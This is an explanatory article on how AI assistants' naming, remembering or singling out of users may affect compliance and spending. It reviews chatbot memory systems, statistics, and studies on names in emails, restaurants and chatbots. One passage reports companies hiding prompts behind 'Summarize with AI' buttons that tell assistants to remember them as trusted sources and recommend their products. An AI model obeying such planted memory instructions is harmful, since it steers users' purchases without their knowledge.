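# How being named, remembered or singled out by an AI affects compliance and spending

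## What does it mean for an AI to recognise someone?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can call users by name, refer to things they said weeks earlier, and present an offer as meant for them in particular. Shopkeepers and fundraisers did all of this long before chatbots existed, and researchers in marketing and health communication have studied it for decades. More recently, general-purpose assistants have begun to keep notes on their users, which they can draw on in almost any conversation, including one about what to buy. Whether this makes people more likely to do what an assistant asks, follow its advice or spend money depends a good deal on how one defines recognition and which results one counts.

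Recognition is any signal that a system has identified a particular person. Naming means addressing a person by name. Remembering means referring to something the person said or did earlier, in the same conversation or a past one. Singling out means telling a person that they are special or chosen, or that something is meant specifically for them. An appeal to "mothers" or "students" does not count, since it applies equally to everyone in the group.

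Content tailoring is separate from recognition. It means changing the substance of advice or an offer to fit the person, whether or not they notice. It can raise sales simply because the offer is better, as when a shoe shop sells more shoes because it stocks the customer's size.

The word "personalisation" blurs this distinction. *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* (ten Klooster, Kip and colleagues, 2024) collects 28 definitions of tailoring and 16 of personalisation from the digital health literature and interviews with ten researchers, and some of them contradict each other. One tradition counts a user's name, or the phrase "especially designed for you", as personalisation, although these only tell people that the material is relevant to them. Another reserves the word for supplying relevant material, such as giving arguments for eating fruit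 only to people who eat none. The definition the paper proposes still covers both an inserted name and an individually adapted treatment, so a finding that "personalisation works" could concern either.

When an AI remembers a user, its advice can also improve, as in an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory. A user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it first lists the user's camera, housing and two flash units, then recommends one trigger by product code and warns that probably no single trigger serves both units. A user might buy that trigger because they warmed to an assistant that remembered their equipment, but more likely because the part fits. The example is good evidence that memory can be useful,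 but it cannot show how recognition affects purchases, because the recollection and the recommendation changed at the same time.

### How an assistant comes to know its user

A language model does not by itself carry anything over from one conversation to the next. It produces each reply from the text in its input, and it seems to recognise a user only because software has added text about them to that input. In this arrangement, usually called chatbot memory, the software stores facts or summaries from past conversations and adds them to the model's input in later ones.

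Microsoft's *Step 4*, part of a tutorial for people who build assistants, contains a working miniature. After each exchange, the program searches the user's message for the words "my name is", takes the next word, capitalises it and stores it. Before the next reply, it adds a line to the model's instructions: "The user's name is Alice. Always address them by name." If it has no name on file, it adds an instruction to ask for one politely. Alice may want only the sum of two and two, but the model still has an instruction to use her name, because a programmer wrote "always". (A user who typed "my name is not important" would go on file as "Not".)

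Commercial assistants do the same thing with more layers. The simplest layer is the profile fields, which the user or the account supplies directly. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can use the account name when relevant and also draws on custom instructions, the standing guidance users write about themselves and the answers they want.

An AI can also recognise someone through saved facts, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes them as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. However, ChatGPT seems to save most of them unprompted. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users who had requested their own data and donated it. Only 84 entries, about 4%, followed an explicit request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*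 (2026) reports a similar share, with under 5% of 7,051 memory updates coming from a user's command. Dash and colleagues identified requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "save", so they will have missed some unusual phrasings, but hardly enough to change the finding that most entries were unprompted.

By the same count, 52% of the entries held psychological information, and one example linked a user's name to a fear of failure in major career decisions. A system with such an entry can draw on far more intimate knowledge of someone than it needs to greet them by name.

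ChatGPT also uses summaries to remember people. Since April 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" has condensed past chats into a running picture of the user. The 2026 version updates that picture as time passes, so a trip planned for July becomes a trip taken in July. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has moved away from periodic summaries. According to its *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the older system refreshed one summary every 24 hours, while the newer one saves separate topics during the chat, so a changed deadline is available in the next conversation. Claude's memory is on by default for personal accounts, but it leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in.

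All this material can exceed what a model can take in at once, so the software has to select from it. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes this problem at Google, where Gemini can draw on a user's email, photos and other records. Gemini 3 accepts a million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, but a user's emails and photos alone often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google's system therefore searches for items relevant to the request and puts a selection into the model's working memory. Claude's chat search uses a similar method, retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds passages in old conversations and gives them to the model along with the new question. ChatGPT searches a user's history only when the history seems likely to improve the answer.

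The last step is insertion, where the products again resemble Microsoft's miniature. OpenAI says that relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones". Researchers can easily copy the method. In a five-day trial of chatbots with memory, reported in *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) put summaries of earlier sessions in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's first message.

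An AI can have information about a user without showing it, and developers can adjust the two separately. ChatGPT users can select "Don't mention this again" for a remembered detail, which makes references to it rarer but leaves the original source in place. A stored preference can also influence a recommendation without anything in the reply revealing it. Conversely, ChatGPT may list the past chats or saved facts behind a reply underneath it, which signals recognition even when the reply itself doesn't seem personalised.

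Recognition can also be mistaken. Venkatachary's examples are a suggested anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left, and heavy metal concerts recommended to someone who had bought tickets for a brother. Some of what is in memory may also have nothing to do with the user. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security researchers found 31 companies that had hidden prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, telling assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. Such an entry could change what people buy without making them feel recognised. Researchers who only switched memory on and off would still attribute those purchases to memory.

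### One request in five versions

Suppose a language-learning service has its chat assistant ask subscribers to renew. One subscriber, Priya, once mentioned why she was studying. The service randomly assigns 5,000 subscribers like her to five versions of the message, 1,000 to each, and fills in each person's name and details. The renewal figures below are invented.

| Version | Message | Renewals per 1,000 |
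|---|---|---|
| Plain | Your annual plan ends on Friday. Would you like to renew it for $60? | 100 |
| Named | Priya, your annual plan ends on Friday. Would you like to renew it for $60? | 110 |
| Remembering | In March you mentioned learning Portuguese for your sister's wedding. Your annual plan ends on Friday. Would you like to renew it for $60? | 120 |
| Singling out | This offer is meant for you in particular. Your annual plan ends on Friday. Would you like to renew it for $60? | 115 |
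| Better-fitting offer | Your annual plan ends on Friday. Would you like to renew just the Portuguese course for $25? | 180 |

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the message arrives, so a difference in renewals larger than chance would produce must come from the wording or the offer. The named and plain versions offer the same product at the same price and deadline and differ by one word, so the comparison isolates the effect of naming about as well as any experiment could.

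Remembering is harder to isolate. The extra sentence shows that the assistant has kept hold of an earlier talk, but it also reminds Priya of the wedding, and the wedding is a reason to renew whoever brings it up. A better comparison would be with a message that opens "Many people learn Portuguese for a family occasion", which supplies a similar motive and a similar length without any recollection. Singling out has a problem of the same sort, because "meant for you in particular" hints that other people cannot have the offer. A sentence such as "We are making this offer to all our subscribers" would be one possible control, although it might make the offer sound less attractive than silence would. (In this experiment the singling-out sentence is also untrue, since a thousand people receive it.)

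The fifth version contains no recognition. Priya sees a cheaper, narrower product, and nothing tells her that the service chose it for her. The 80 extra renewals reflect the combined effect of the tailored content and the lower price.

A real memory feature would probably change everything at once, with the assistant greeting Priya, mentioning the wedding and offering the Portuguese course. Comparing that message with the plain one would show the service whether the combination increases sales, which may be all it wants to know. To find out what the recollection contributes, the service would need to compare the fifth version with a sixth that combines the same $25 offer with the sentence about March, so that only the recollection varies. Google's button for regenerating a Gemini reply without personalisation is a poor test of recognition for the same reason, since it removes the better-informed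 content along with any sign of familiarity.

Even a clean comparison shows only the average effect. If the sentence about March persuaded 50 people to renew and put off 50 others who would otherwise have renewed, total renewals would be the same as with the plain version. Psychologists call one source of such losses reactance, the resistance people feel when they think their freedom to choose is under pressure.

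### What studies count as a result

The renewals in the table measure compliance, which means doing what a request asks, not just stating an intention to do it. They do not measure revenue. The better-fitting offer has the highest compliance but earns the least. Its 180 renewals at $25 each bring in $4,500, while the plain version's 100 renewals at $60 each bring in $6,000.

Advice uptake is even further from behaviour. It is how far people say they accept advice and will act on it, usually on a rating scale right after the conversation. Priya might fully agree that she should keep studying, then let her plan lapse on Friday because $60 is too much. She could also pay without accepting any advice, because she forgot to cancel.

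Disclosure, meaning how much people reveal about themselves, matters commercially because an AI can use what they reveal to recognise them later, but a user who tells a chatbot about a wedding spends nothing and doesn't commit to a purchase. Researchers measure disclosure either by asking people what they shared or by counting what they revealed in the transcripts. Time spent is also ambiguous, because a long session may mean that the user enjoys the conversation or that the assistant keeps failing to answer the question. For a companion app, which sells an ongoing relationship with an AI character, more time may well lead to more payment, but under a flat monthly fee a user who chats for twice as long each month pays the same.

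In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, closeness, reported disclosure, counted disclosure and advice uptake did not all change together. A study that finds an effect on one of these measures therefore gives a reason to measure spending, but does not provide an estimate of it.

### How large is an effect?

In the example, naming raises renewals from 10% to 11%. That is a rise of one percentage point, which is the difference between the two rates, and a relative increase of 10%, which is that difference divided by the starting rate. Both figures are correct, but the relative one sounds much more impressive and means little without the starting rate. A rise from 1% to 1.1% is also a relative increase of 10%, yet it adds one renewal per thousand people instead of ten.

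The one-point difference in the table could also be due to chance. With 1,000 people in each group and renewal rates near 10%, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 3.7. The invented result is therefore compatible with naming having no effect or slightly reducing renewals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point, the service would need about 15,000 people per version. Small experiments on naming or remembering can easily miss effects that would be worth a significant amount of money to a company with millions of customers.

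For ratings, researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose people rate their willingness to follow advice from 1 to 7, and the average is 4.0 with a plain chatbot and 4.3 with one that remembers them. If the standard deviation is 1.5, d is 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2, which researchers usually call small. If people agreed more closely and the standard deviation were only 0.6, the same gap would give a d of 0.5, usually called medium. When d is 0.2 and scores follow a bell curve, a randomly picked person from the higher group outscores one from the lower group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

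The choice of standard deviation also affects d. Akbulut and colleagues divide by the spread that their statistical model leaves unexplained. When the same people give ratings day after day, this spread excludes the stable differences between them, so it is smaller than the raw spread and gives a larger d for the same gap. Two studies that use different standard deviations can therefore report the same d for different gaps on the same scale.

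## Does naming, remembering or singling out a person make them buy, click or give?

Researchers tested the effects of being recognized long before chatbots could give shopping advice. Most of their experiments concern naming, usually by a teacher, a waiter or a marketing email. Several found that people bought or clicked more, although the purchases were often tiny and a later attempt to repeat the best-known email result failed. The evidence on singling people out is much weaker, and the largest case, at a dating site, comes from a lawsuit.

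### A professor selling cookies

*What's in a Name?* (Howard, Gengler and Jain, 1995) reports three experiments in which someone who remembered a person's name then asked that person to buy something. *Techniques of Social Influence* (Dolinski, 2016) describes how they worked. Students introduced themselves at the first class of a course and signed up for individual meetings with the professor. When each student arrived, the professor greeted them by first name and surname, greeted them impersonally, or made it clear that he could not remember their name. After a short talk, he mentioned that his wife was selling cookies to raise money for a church that ran charitable campaigns. The researchers recorded how many packages, if any, each student bought.

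Students whom the professor greeted by name bought more often, and bought more packages, than students he greeted impersonally. Students whose names he had visibly forgotten bought about as much as those he greeted impersonally. The difference therefore came from remembering names, and forgetting them did no detectable harm. Without the impersonal greeting, the experiment could not have shown whether remembering pleases people or forgetting offends them.

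In the other two experiments, Howard and colleagues found that students perceived the remembered name as a compliment, and that this perception statistically accounted for at least part of the link between the name and the purchase. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers randomly assigned the greetings but not how students perceived them. One experiment also varied how likely the professor was to remember a name, because being remembered is more flattering when it is less likely. In the other, students attempted a reasoning task and were randomly told that they had succeeded or failed. The name had its clearest effect on cookie sales among students who had just been told they failed, presumably because they had more need of a compliment.

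There is an obvious objection to all this. A professor has power over students, and a student might worry that a professor who remembers names will also remember refusals. Howard (1997), in *The Name Remembrance Effect*, tested this by giving some students a way to refuse unseen. After the students had filled in an anonymous course evaluation, the professor offered them cookies at 25 cents each. For half of them the cookies and a money box were on a table in front of him. He told the other half that the cookies were in another room, where they could help themselves. Dolinski gives the share of students who bought:

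| | Professor remembered the name | Professor forgot the name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies in front of the professor | 92% | 50% | 42 points |
| Cookies in another room | 64% | 25% | 39 points |
| Both together | 77% | 38% | 39 points |

Students clearly did care about being watched, since the professor's presence added 25 to 28 points whichever greeting he used. But remembering their names added about 40 points whether or not he could see what they did. If fear had been the main reason, the effect should have been much smaller when he couldn't. The students' answers to questions about unfair assessment did not depend on the greeting either.

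A difference of 39 points is enormous by the standards of marketing, but here it measures whether students spent 25 cents when their own teacher asked them to. The 1997 experiment also had no impersonal greeting for comparison. It compared students the professor remembered with students who had just heard that he did not know who they were, so only the 1995 result gives a reason to credit the whole gap to remembering. These experiments don't show that using someone's name would make them accept a $60 subscription.

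Sometimes nearly everyone complies, and recognition changes only how quickly they do it. In a related experiment by Howard and Gengler, which Dolinski also describes, a professor asked students to fill in a questionnaire and return it as soon as possible. Nobody refused, but students he addressed by name started after about two and a half hours on average, compared with five hours for those whose names he seemed to have forgotten. They also returned the questionnaire about an hour sooner.

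Dolinski's own experiment, at a Polish vocational school, tested whether the person who uses the name must also make the request. A trainee teacher greeted pupils as they left a classroom, some by name and others without it. Then she, or a colleague moments later, asked them to complete a 60-question survey at home. Nearly all the pupils handed it in, but being greeted by name made them faster only when the trainee who greeted them also made the request.

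The trainee had written down the pupils' names in the order they would come out of the door rather than memorising them. The pupils only had to believe that she remembered them. An AI assistant is in the same position, but most people know that software keeps lists, so being named by an assistant may be much less of a compliment than being named by a teacher who has met the class once.

For the same reason, these experiments do not isolate the effect of naming. A professor who greets a student by name after one lesson has also remembered the name, and the student seems to take the remembering as the compliment. Marketing emails come closer to testing naming alone, because hardly anyone who sees their name in an advertisement thinks someone at the company made an effort to learn it.

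### A name in the subject line

Sahni, Wheeler and Chintagunta (2018), in *Personalization in Email Marketing*, ran randomised experiments in which three organisations sent emails to millions of people. Chicago Booth's *Open This, [NAME]! Why Personalized Email Subject Lines Work* identifies the organisations as a large online test-preparation company, the South American marketplace MercadoLibre and Stanford University. In the main experiment, the test-preparation company put the recipient's name in the subject line of some emails but not others. The name gives no information about the product, so the experiment tests the effect of naming without tailored content.

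The name raised the opening rate from 9.05% to 10.80% and the rate of sales leads (potential customers who had shown an interest) from 0.39% to 0.51%.

| Per 10,000 emails | Without the name | With the name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the email | 905 | 1,080 | +175 |
| Became a sales lead | 39 | 51 | +12 |
| Unsubscribed | 120 | 100 | −20 |
| Leads per 100 opened emails | 4.3 | 4.7 | +0.4 |

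The 12 extra leads are a relative increase of 31%. If the 1,080 opened emails had produced leads at the old rate of 4.3%, the company would have had about 46 or 47 leads, seven or eight more than without the name. This suggests that roughly two thirds of the gain came from more emails being opened, and the remaining four or five leads came from the higher yield per opened email.

This split is less certain than the totals. The company randomly chose who would see their name, but the recipients chose whether to open the email. The two groups of 10,000 are therefore comparable, but the 905 openers and the 1,080 openers may not be, because the second group includes people who would have ignored an email without their name on it. Two explanations fit the totals in the table equally well. The usual openers may have behaved as before and produced 39 leads, in which case the 175 added openers were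 keener than the rest and produced the other 12, a rate of nearly 7%. Or the added openers may have been idly curious, with only 2% becoming leads. The usual openers must then have responded at a rate above 5%, which would mean that the name also changed how they read the email.

Sahni and colleagues favour an explanation of the second kind, in which a name leads people to read the rest of the message more carefully. According to Chicago Booth, the test-preparation company also offered some recipients a discount, which produced more leads only when the email included a name. This fits that explanation, but more people would also have seen the discount if the name had only led more of them to open the email.

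The company valued a lead at about $100, so adding the name was worth around $1,200 per 10,000 emails and cost almost nothing. The company now routinely adds names to its subject lines. However, the $100 is an average, and the extra leads may have been more or less likely than others to end up paying for a course. Leads are not purchases, though they are much closer to spending than opened emails are.

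The results from the other organisations pointed the same way. Across the experiments, Science Says' *The effect of [first name] in email subject lines* reports relative increases of 6% to 23% in opens and 7% to 32% in clicks, while unsubscribing fell by 11% to 17%. The fall in unsubscribing is useful evidence because people who found the name intrusive could easily have unsubscribed.

### When the first name stopped working

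An alumni club that gives career advice to university students later tried the same change in German. It emailed students an invitation to join a career platform, with a subject line about a successful start to their careers. For about half of them, the subject line began with their first name. Of the 1,773 students who saw their name, 56.9% opened the email, compared with 58.5% of the 1,748 who did not. The share who clicked was 4.5% in both groups.

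The club's trial had only around 3,500 students, compared with millions of emails, so it may have been too small to detect the earlier effect. Whether it was depends on whether one expects the same proportional increase or the same gain in percentage points. At the test-preparation company, the name increased opening by about a fifth. The same proportional increase would have raised the club's opening rate from 58.5% to about 70%, which a trial of this size would almost certainly have detected. But the company's gain was only 1.75 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size, the club would have needed about 12,400 students in each group, seven times as many as it had.

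A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published rates, runs from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 1.7. This excludes even a 6% proportional rise, the bottom of the range in the earlier experiments, since 6% of 58.5 is 3.5 points. A gain of 1.75 points is almost exactly at the interval's upper limit. The trial is less informative about clicks. If the name had raised clicks by 31%, as it had raised leads at the test-preparation company, the club would have had only about an even chance of detecting the increase.

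The club's readers were also unusually willing to open its emails. When more than half of recipients would open a message anyway, adding a name can sway fewer people than when nine in ten would ignore it. So the club's result is good evidence that a first name doesn't raise open rates by the same proportion everywhere, but weaker evidence that first names have stopped working.

The same researchers ran a second trial with a start-up that makes tools for managing social media accounts. The start-up invited local and regional politicians to take a survey, and addressed about half of them by title and surname, as in "Mr Smith". This time, using the name did seem to help. The opening rate was 38.8% among the 1,846 politicians addressed by name and 34.7% among the other 1,854, a gain of 4.1 percentage points with an interval from about 1 to 7. Clicks rose from 4.3% to 4.9%, which could easily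 be chance.

Habituation could explain the contrast. The emails that Sahni and colleagues studied date from 2014, and marketers have since made first names in subject lines routine, while "Mr Smith" is still unusual enough to be noticed. This is plausible, but these trials only suggest it, because they differ in other ways. Students differ from politicians in age and in how much marketing they receive, a career platform differs from a survey, and no group received both forms of address. The earlier emails also went to different people in different countries. To test for habituation, a sender could put first names in every email to a random half of its new subscribers for a year, then check whether a name works less well on them than on the others.

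More recent data do not suggest that the effect has vanished. MarTech's *FREE! The email subject line rules that don't hold up!* reports on a University of Helsinki analysis of 31,812 marketing subject lines, which companies had sent a combined 4.6 billion times. Personalised lines had modestly higher opening rates. But if companies choose which emails to personalise, they may do it more often in campaigns to loyal customers, who open more emails anyway, and a larger sample does not remove that bias. The Helsinki researchers advise senders to test names on their own audience, because earlier studies had reached conflicting results depending on the audience and on how close people were to buying.

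### Names in restaurants and shops

In a restaurant, customers can see who is using their name, and their spending can be measured from the bill. Science Says, which summarizes marketing research, describes four experiments, one at a suburban Australian restaurant and three online. Customers whom staff addressed by name spent more, accepted more offers of extras and were more satisfied. This is closer to ordinary spending than buying cookies for a church, although only one of the experiments took place in a real restaurant.

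Coffee chains use names to match drinks to buyers. In *The Starbucks Effect*, Lim, van Osselaer and colleagues (2023) ran six studies, including a field study and an experiment with real incentives, to find out when calling an order by name helps a retailer and when it hurts.

Some well-known results about tipping involve the waiter's name rather than the customer's. Waiting staff who introduced themselves by their first names averaged tips of 23%, against 15% when they did not. The introduction may make the waiter seem friendlier or more of an individual, but it doesn't show that the waiter knows who the customer is. Likewise, an assistant that says "I'm Claude" gives no sign that it recognises the user.

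Repeating a customer's words is a borderline case of remembering. Dolinski describes experiments in which waiters who repeated customers' words while taking orders received larger tips, and sales staff in electronics and cosmetics shops who did something similar sold more. He treats this as imitation, like copying someone's gestures. But repeating an order also shows that the waiter has taken in what the customer just said, which counts as remembering as defined here. In a related experiment on charitable donations, Dolinski and colleagues found that repeating a person's words worked equally well in a different order, as long as the meaning stayed the same. This is compatible with the idea that people respond to being understood. Separating that effect from imitation would take a further comparison, perhaps with a waiter who copies the customer's tone and gestures but writes the order down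 without repeating it. Customers may also tip more because repeating an order reduces mistakes.

### Sharing a name with someone

In *Name Similarity Encourages Generosity*, Munz, Jung and Alter (2020) worked with a US charity platform that raises money for classroom projects. They emailed potential donors about a real teacher who shared the donor's surname. Compared with a standard email, the matching surname increased opens by about 27% and doubled the average donation.

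The effect on actual giving is striking, but it is mostly not an effect of recognition. The email tells the donor something about the teacher, and any other Smith could receive the same one. A donor may feel a tie to a namesake without any sense that the charity knows who they are. The experiment is closer to content tailoring, because the platform used the donor's surname to choose which teacher would receive the money. The subject line overlaps a little with naming, since the teacher's surname is also the reader's own and may catch the eye. This could account for some of the increase in emails opened.

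Other experiments remove even this overlap. In one that Dolinski describes, a volunteer outside a laboratory collected money for a severely ill girl while wearing a badge with either the participant's first name or a different one. People gave more when the volunteer seemed to share their name, but no more than usual when only the girl did. In another experiment, students were more willing to answer a questionnaire when the person who emailed them signed with the same surname as theirs. In both cases the name belonged to somebody else, and participants could put the match down to coincidence.

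An AI assistant that calls a donor "Ms Smith" does not come to share her surname, so the doubled donations can't be used to estimate the effect of its greeting.

### "Someone's interested in you"

Dating sites can single people out by telling them that a particular person has noticed them. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Match Group over such messages on Match.com. Free users could receive expressions of interest but had to subscribe to read messages or see who had sent them. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2019), each contact automatically triggered an email advertisement. One read, "You caught his eye and now he's expressed interest in you". Another used the recipient's username, reported that one woman had shown interest that month, and offered 25% off a subscription.

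The FTC alleged that many of these admirers were probably fraudsters and that Match had reason to know it. The company screened accounts for likely scams. The complaint alleges that until mid-2018, Match withheld suspect accounts' emails from paying subscribers but delivered them to free users while it was still reviewing the accounts. A free user who then subscribed might find a scammer's message, or a notice that the sender's profile was "unavailable".

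The FTC reports that, by Match's own analysis, consumers bought 499,691 subscriptions between June 2016 and May 2018 within 24 hours of receiving an advertisement about a fraudulent contact. Over almost the same period, about 2.25 million free users received emails that Match would have held back from subscribers, and more than 250,000 of those users, about one in nine, subscribed within a day.

The courts did not settle what these figures mean. In March 2022 a judge narrowed the case because, according to Law360, Match was not liable for fraudulent messages written by third parties. Morris (2025), in *Match Group agrees to pay $14 million to the FTC*, reported an August 2025 settlement. The terms the FTC lists cover Match's guarantees, its practice of locking customers out of accounts they had paid for, and its cancellation process, but not the messages about admirers.

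The subscription figures are large, and they measure payment, which few of the experiments do, but they have no control group. Some of the people who subscribed after a message would have subscribed that day anyway, and there are good reasons to think there were many of them. Someone who has just put up a profile is likely to attract attention and to be thinking about paying. Frequent messages also make coincidences more common. If a free user receives a message on ten well-separated days of a month and decides to subscribe for an unrelated reason, such as a friend's recommendation, there is about a one in three chance that the decision will fall in the 24 hours after a message.

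Messages about fraudulent contacts therefore caused at most 499,691 subscriptions within a day, though they may have caused others later. The true number within a day could be most of that total or a small part of it. The case does show that a company thought it worth tracking how many subscriptions followed such messages, and that a very large number of people paid soon after reading that somebody had chosen them.

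Match could have measured the effect of the advertisements by withholding them from a random sample of free users for a few weeks and comparing subscriptions. But that would not have isolated the effect of being singled out, because the advertisements also gave people practical reasons to pay. Subscribing was the only way to find out who had written to them, and some advertisements included a discount. A fairer comparison would have offered everyone the same price and told half of them only that subscribers can read their messages.

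## Why would recognition make people agree, and when does it put them off?

Students bought more cookies from a professor who knew their names, and people opened more emails that had their own name in the subject line. Several different processes could explain these results. Some should work equally well when software recognises the person, but others depend on someone having made an effort, so what an AI assistant can do depends on which process is responsible. The processes also lead to different predictions about Priya, the language learner whose subscription runs out on Friday.

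### Six explanations

The simplest explanation is that people notice their own name, so they are more likely to read a message that contains it. If so, a name should help most in messages people might otherwise skip, as in a crowded inbox, and hardly at all in a chat they opened themselves and are already reading. Closer reading should make a good offer more persuasive and a poor one less so. It should not matter who put the name there or why.

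A name may also work as a compliment, as the students in Howard and colleagues' study perceived it. Priya would then be responding to the idea that somebody thought her worth remembering, so the effect should be smaller when she knows the name was added automatically. The service could test this by telling a random half of its subscribers that software inserts a name into every message. The announcement should reduce renewals if names work as compliments, but not if they work by catching the eye.

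People treat memory as a sign of what others value. In *Deliberate memory display can enhance conveyed value*, Pintea and Ray (2025) asked 61 students to play an employer who has watched a job candidate's video and must turn her down. They told some to convey that her information mattered to them, some to show that they remembered details, and the rest to convey that it did not matter. To 84 other students who read the rejections, employers who cited details seemed to value the interview as much as those told to convey that it mattered, but seemed to like the candidate less. This suggests that remembering conveys more than friendliness. Only 29% of the students told to convey value cited a detail, so an assistant that does so in every conversation is doing something people rarely do. However, the readers were judging rejections meant for someone else, and every employer was human.

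People also tend to return favours. If the assistant helped Priya write a wedding toast, she may feel she owes it a subscription renewal. She should feel this towards the assistant that helped her, not towards an equally good one. Fogg and Nass (1997) tested this with 76 people in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*. A computer ran what looked like a web search for each participant and returned either very useful or mediocre results. Participants could then help a computer by comparing colours on the screen, half of them on the same computer and half on an identical one. Those who had received useful results averaged 11.0 comparisons for the computer that had helped them and 5.9 for the other one. Those who had received mediocre results made more mistakes if they stayed with the same computer, as if they were retaliating.

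The groups had only about 19 people each, and the computer gave no sign of knowing who they were. But chatbot memory could indirectly affect whether people return favours, because an assistant that mentions the toast is recognisably the one that helped, while one that starts every conversation from nothing is rather like the identical machine across the room. No experiment described in this section tests this.

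People can also agree to a request because they want to be consistent with something they said earlier, even without a compliment or a favour. Priya said in March that she was learning Portuguese for her sister's wedding, and letting the plan lapse would be inconsistent with that. A reminder should therefore work only if it concerns something she committed herself to and the request follows from it, so mentioning her dog would have no effect. Finding the remark in her own diary should work about as well as being reminded by an AI.

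Recognition can also suggest competence. A source that knows Priya's level, her free evenings and the date of the wedding is more likely to recommend the right course, so she has good reason to give its advice more weight. If this is why she agrees, personal facts should raise her trust in the advice only when they bear on the question.

The last possible explanation is habit. Clifford Nass and other researchers argued from the 1990s that people apply social rules such as politeness to computers, even though they know that computers have no feelings. This explains how compliments and favours could work between a person and a machine, so it does not really compete with those explanations. Unlike them, it implies that human-like touches that involve no recognition, such as a chatbot calling itself "I", should also make people more agreeable.

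### A bank's chatbot called Alex

Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2020), in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, tested consistency and social habit in one experiment. Their 153 German participants asked a bank's chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. For some, the chatbot introduced itself as Alex, spoke as "I", asked how they were and responded to the answer. It also made a small request of some participants, to rate the chat from one to five stars, before asking everyone to fill in a questionnaire that would take five to seven minutes. The table shows how many agreed to the questionnaire.

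| | No small request first | Small request first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 63% | 77% |
| Human-like wording | 84% | 95% |

Human-like wording raised agreement by about 20 points, and participants' sense of human contact statistically accounted for much of the increase. Nothing in the wording told them that the bank knew who they were, although responding to their small talk is a slight form of remembering. The result fits the idea of social habit. It also complicates studies of recognition, because a chatbot that greets people by name usually sounds friendlier too, and the friendliness alone might produce the effect.

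The small request added 11 to 14 points, and its effect did not depend on how much human contact people felt, which makes sense if the pressure comes from their own earlier behaviour. But the result is much less secure than it looks, because the researchers removed 22 people who had refused the star rating and had no such reason to remove uncooperative people from the other groups. Suppose 90 people received the small request and 68 remained after the removals. At the reported rates, about 58 of them agreed to the questionnaire. If all 22 of the people removed would have refused it, the rate among the original 90 would be about 65%, compared with about 74% among people who received no small request. This is the worst case, but it means the removals could account for the whole effect.

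Participants also only had to click yes. The conversation stopped there, so nobody knows how many would have finished the questionnaire.

### A memory that costs nothing

Signalling theory, used in biology and economics, holds that a signal is credible when it takes effort or resources to send, or is hard to fake. This explains why being named by a teacher may flatter people more than being named by software. *Appropriateness of Empathy in AI* (2026) applies the theory to chatbots and counts the use of details that a user has disclosed as one sign of effort in a reply. But an assistant with chatbot memory can use such details with almost no effort. The software would have stored the wedding however Priya had behaved, so if she thinks about it, she should learn nothing from the recollection about how anyone regards her.

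Some evidence suggests that effort matters in this way. In *Memory accessibility as a cue for perceived importance*, Murphy, Stefanidi and Brewer (2025) tested people's memory of 20 scientific theories, then asked them to rate each theory's importance. People gave higher ratings to the theories they recalled, but this bias shrank when they only had to recognise them, which is easier. The effort of remembering may have made a theory seem important. That experiment concerned people's own memories, but people seem to judge other people's messages in a similar way. According to *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), readers see the sender of a friendly message as less warm when the message is labelled as written with AI's help.

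The clearest evidence comes from *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025), which reports nine studies with more than 6,000 people. Participants rated identical messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human, rather than an AI, had written them. The difference came mainly from messages that expressed shared feeling and care. A message like "I remembered your sister's wedding" expresses a similar kind of care.

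But people do not completely discount a machine's attention. In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. Those who received flattery knew it had nothing to do with their performance, but they still felt better, rated their performance more highly and liked the computer more than people who received generic feedback. Their responses were much like those of the sincerely praised group. The experiment suggests that praise can be pleasant even when people know it carries no information, but with about 14 people in each group and only ratings as outcomes, it can't show whether flattered users would go on to do anything for the computer.

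*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which people picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and then read a reply that really came from that source. People picked humans more often, yet they rated the AI replies as better, more effective at making them feel heard, and showing more effort. They apparently judged effort by the text itself rather than by how much work went into writing it.

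The findings of Wenger and colleagues are compatible with those of Rubin and colleagues, who kept the words the same and changed only what people believed about the author. Wenger and colleagues let the words differ too, and better words could easily outweigh a penalty for coming from a machine. They also collected ratings only from people who had chosen the source they were rating. The results suggest that a machine's compliment has some value, though less than a person's, and that a well-written one may still do better than a clumsy one from a person.

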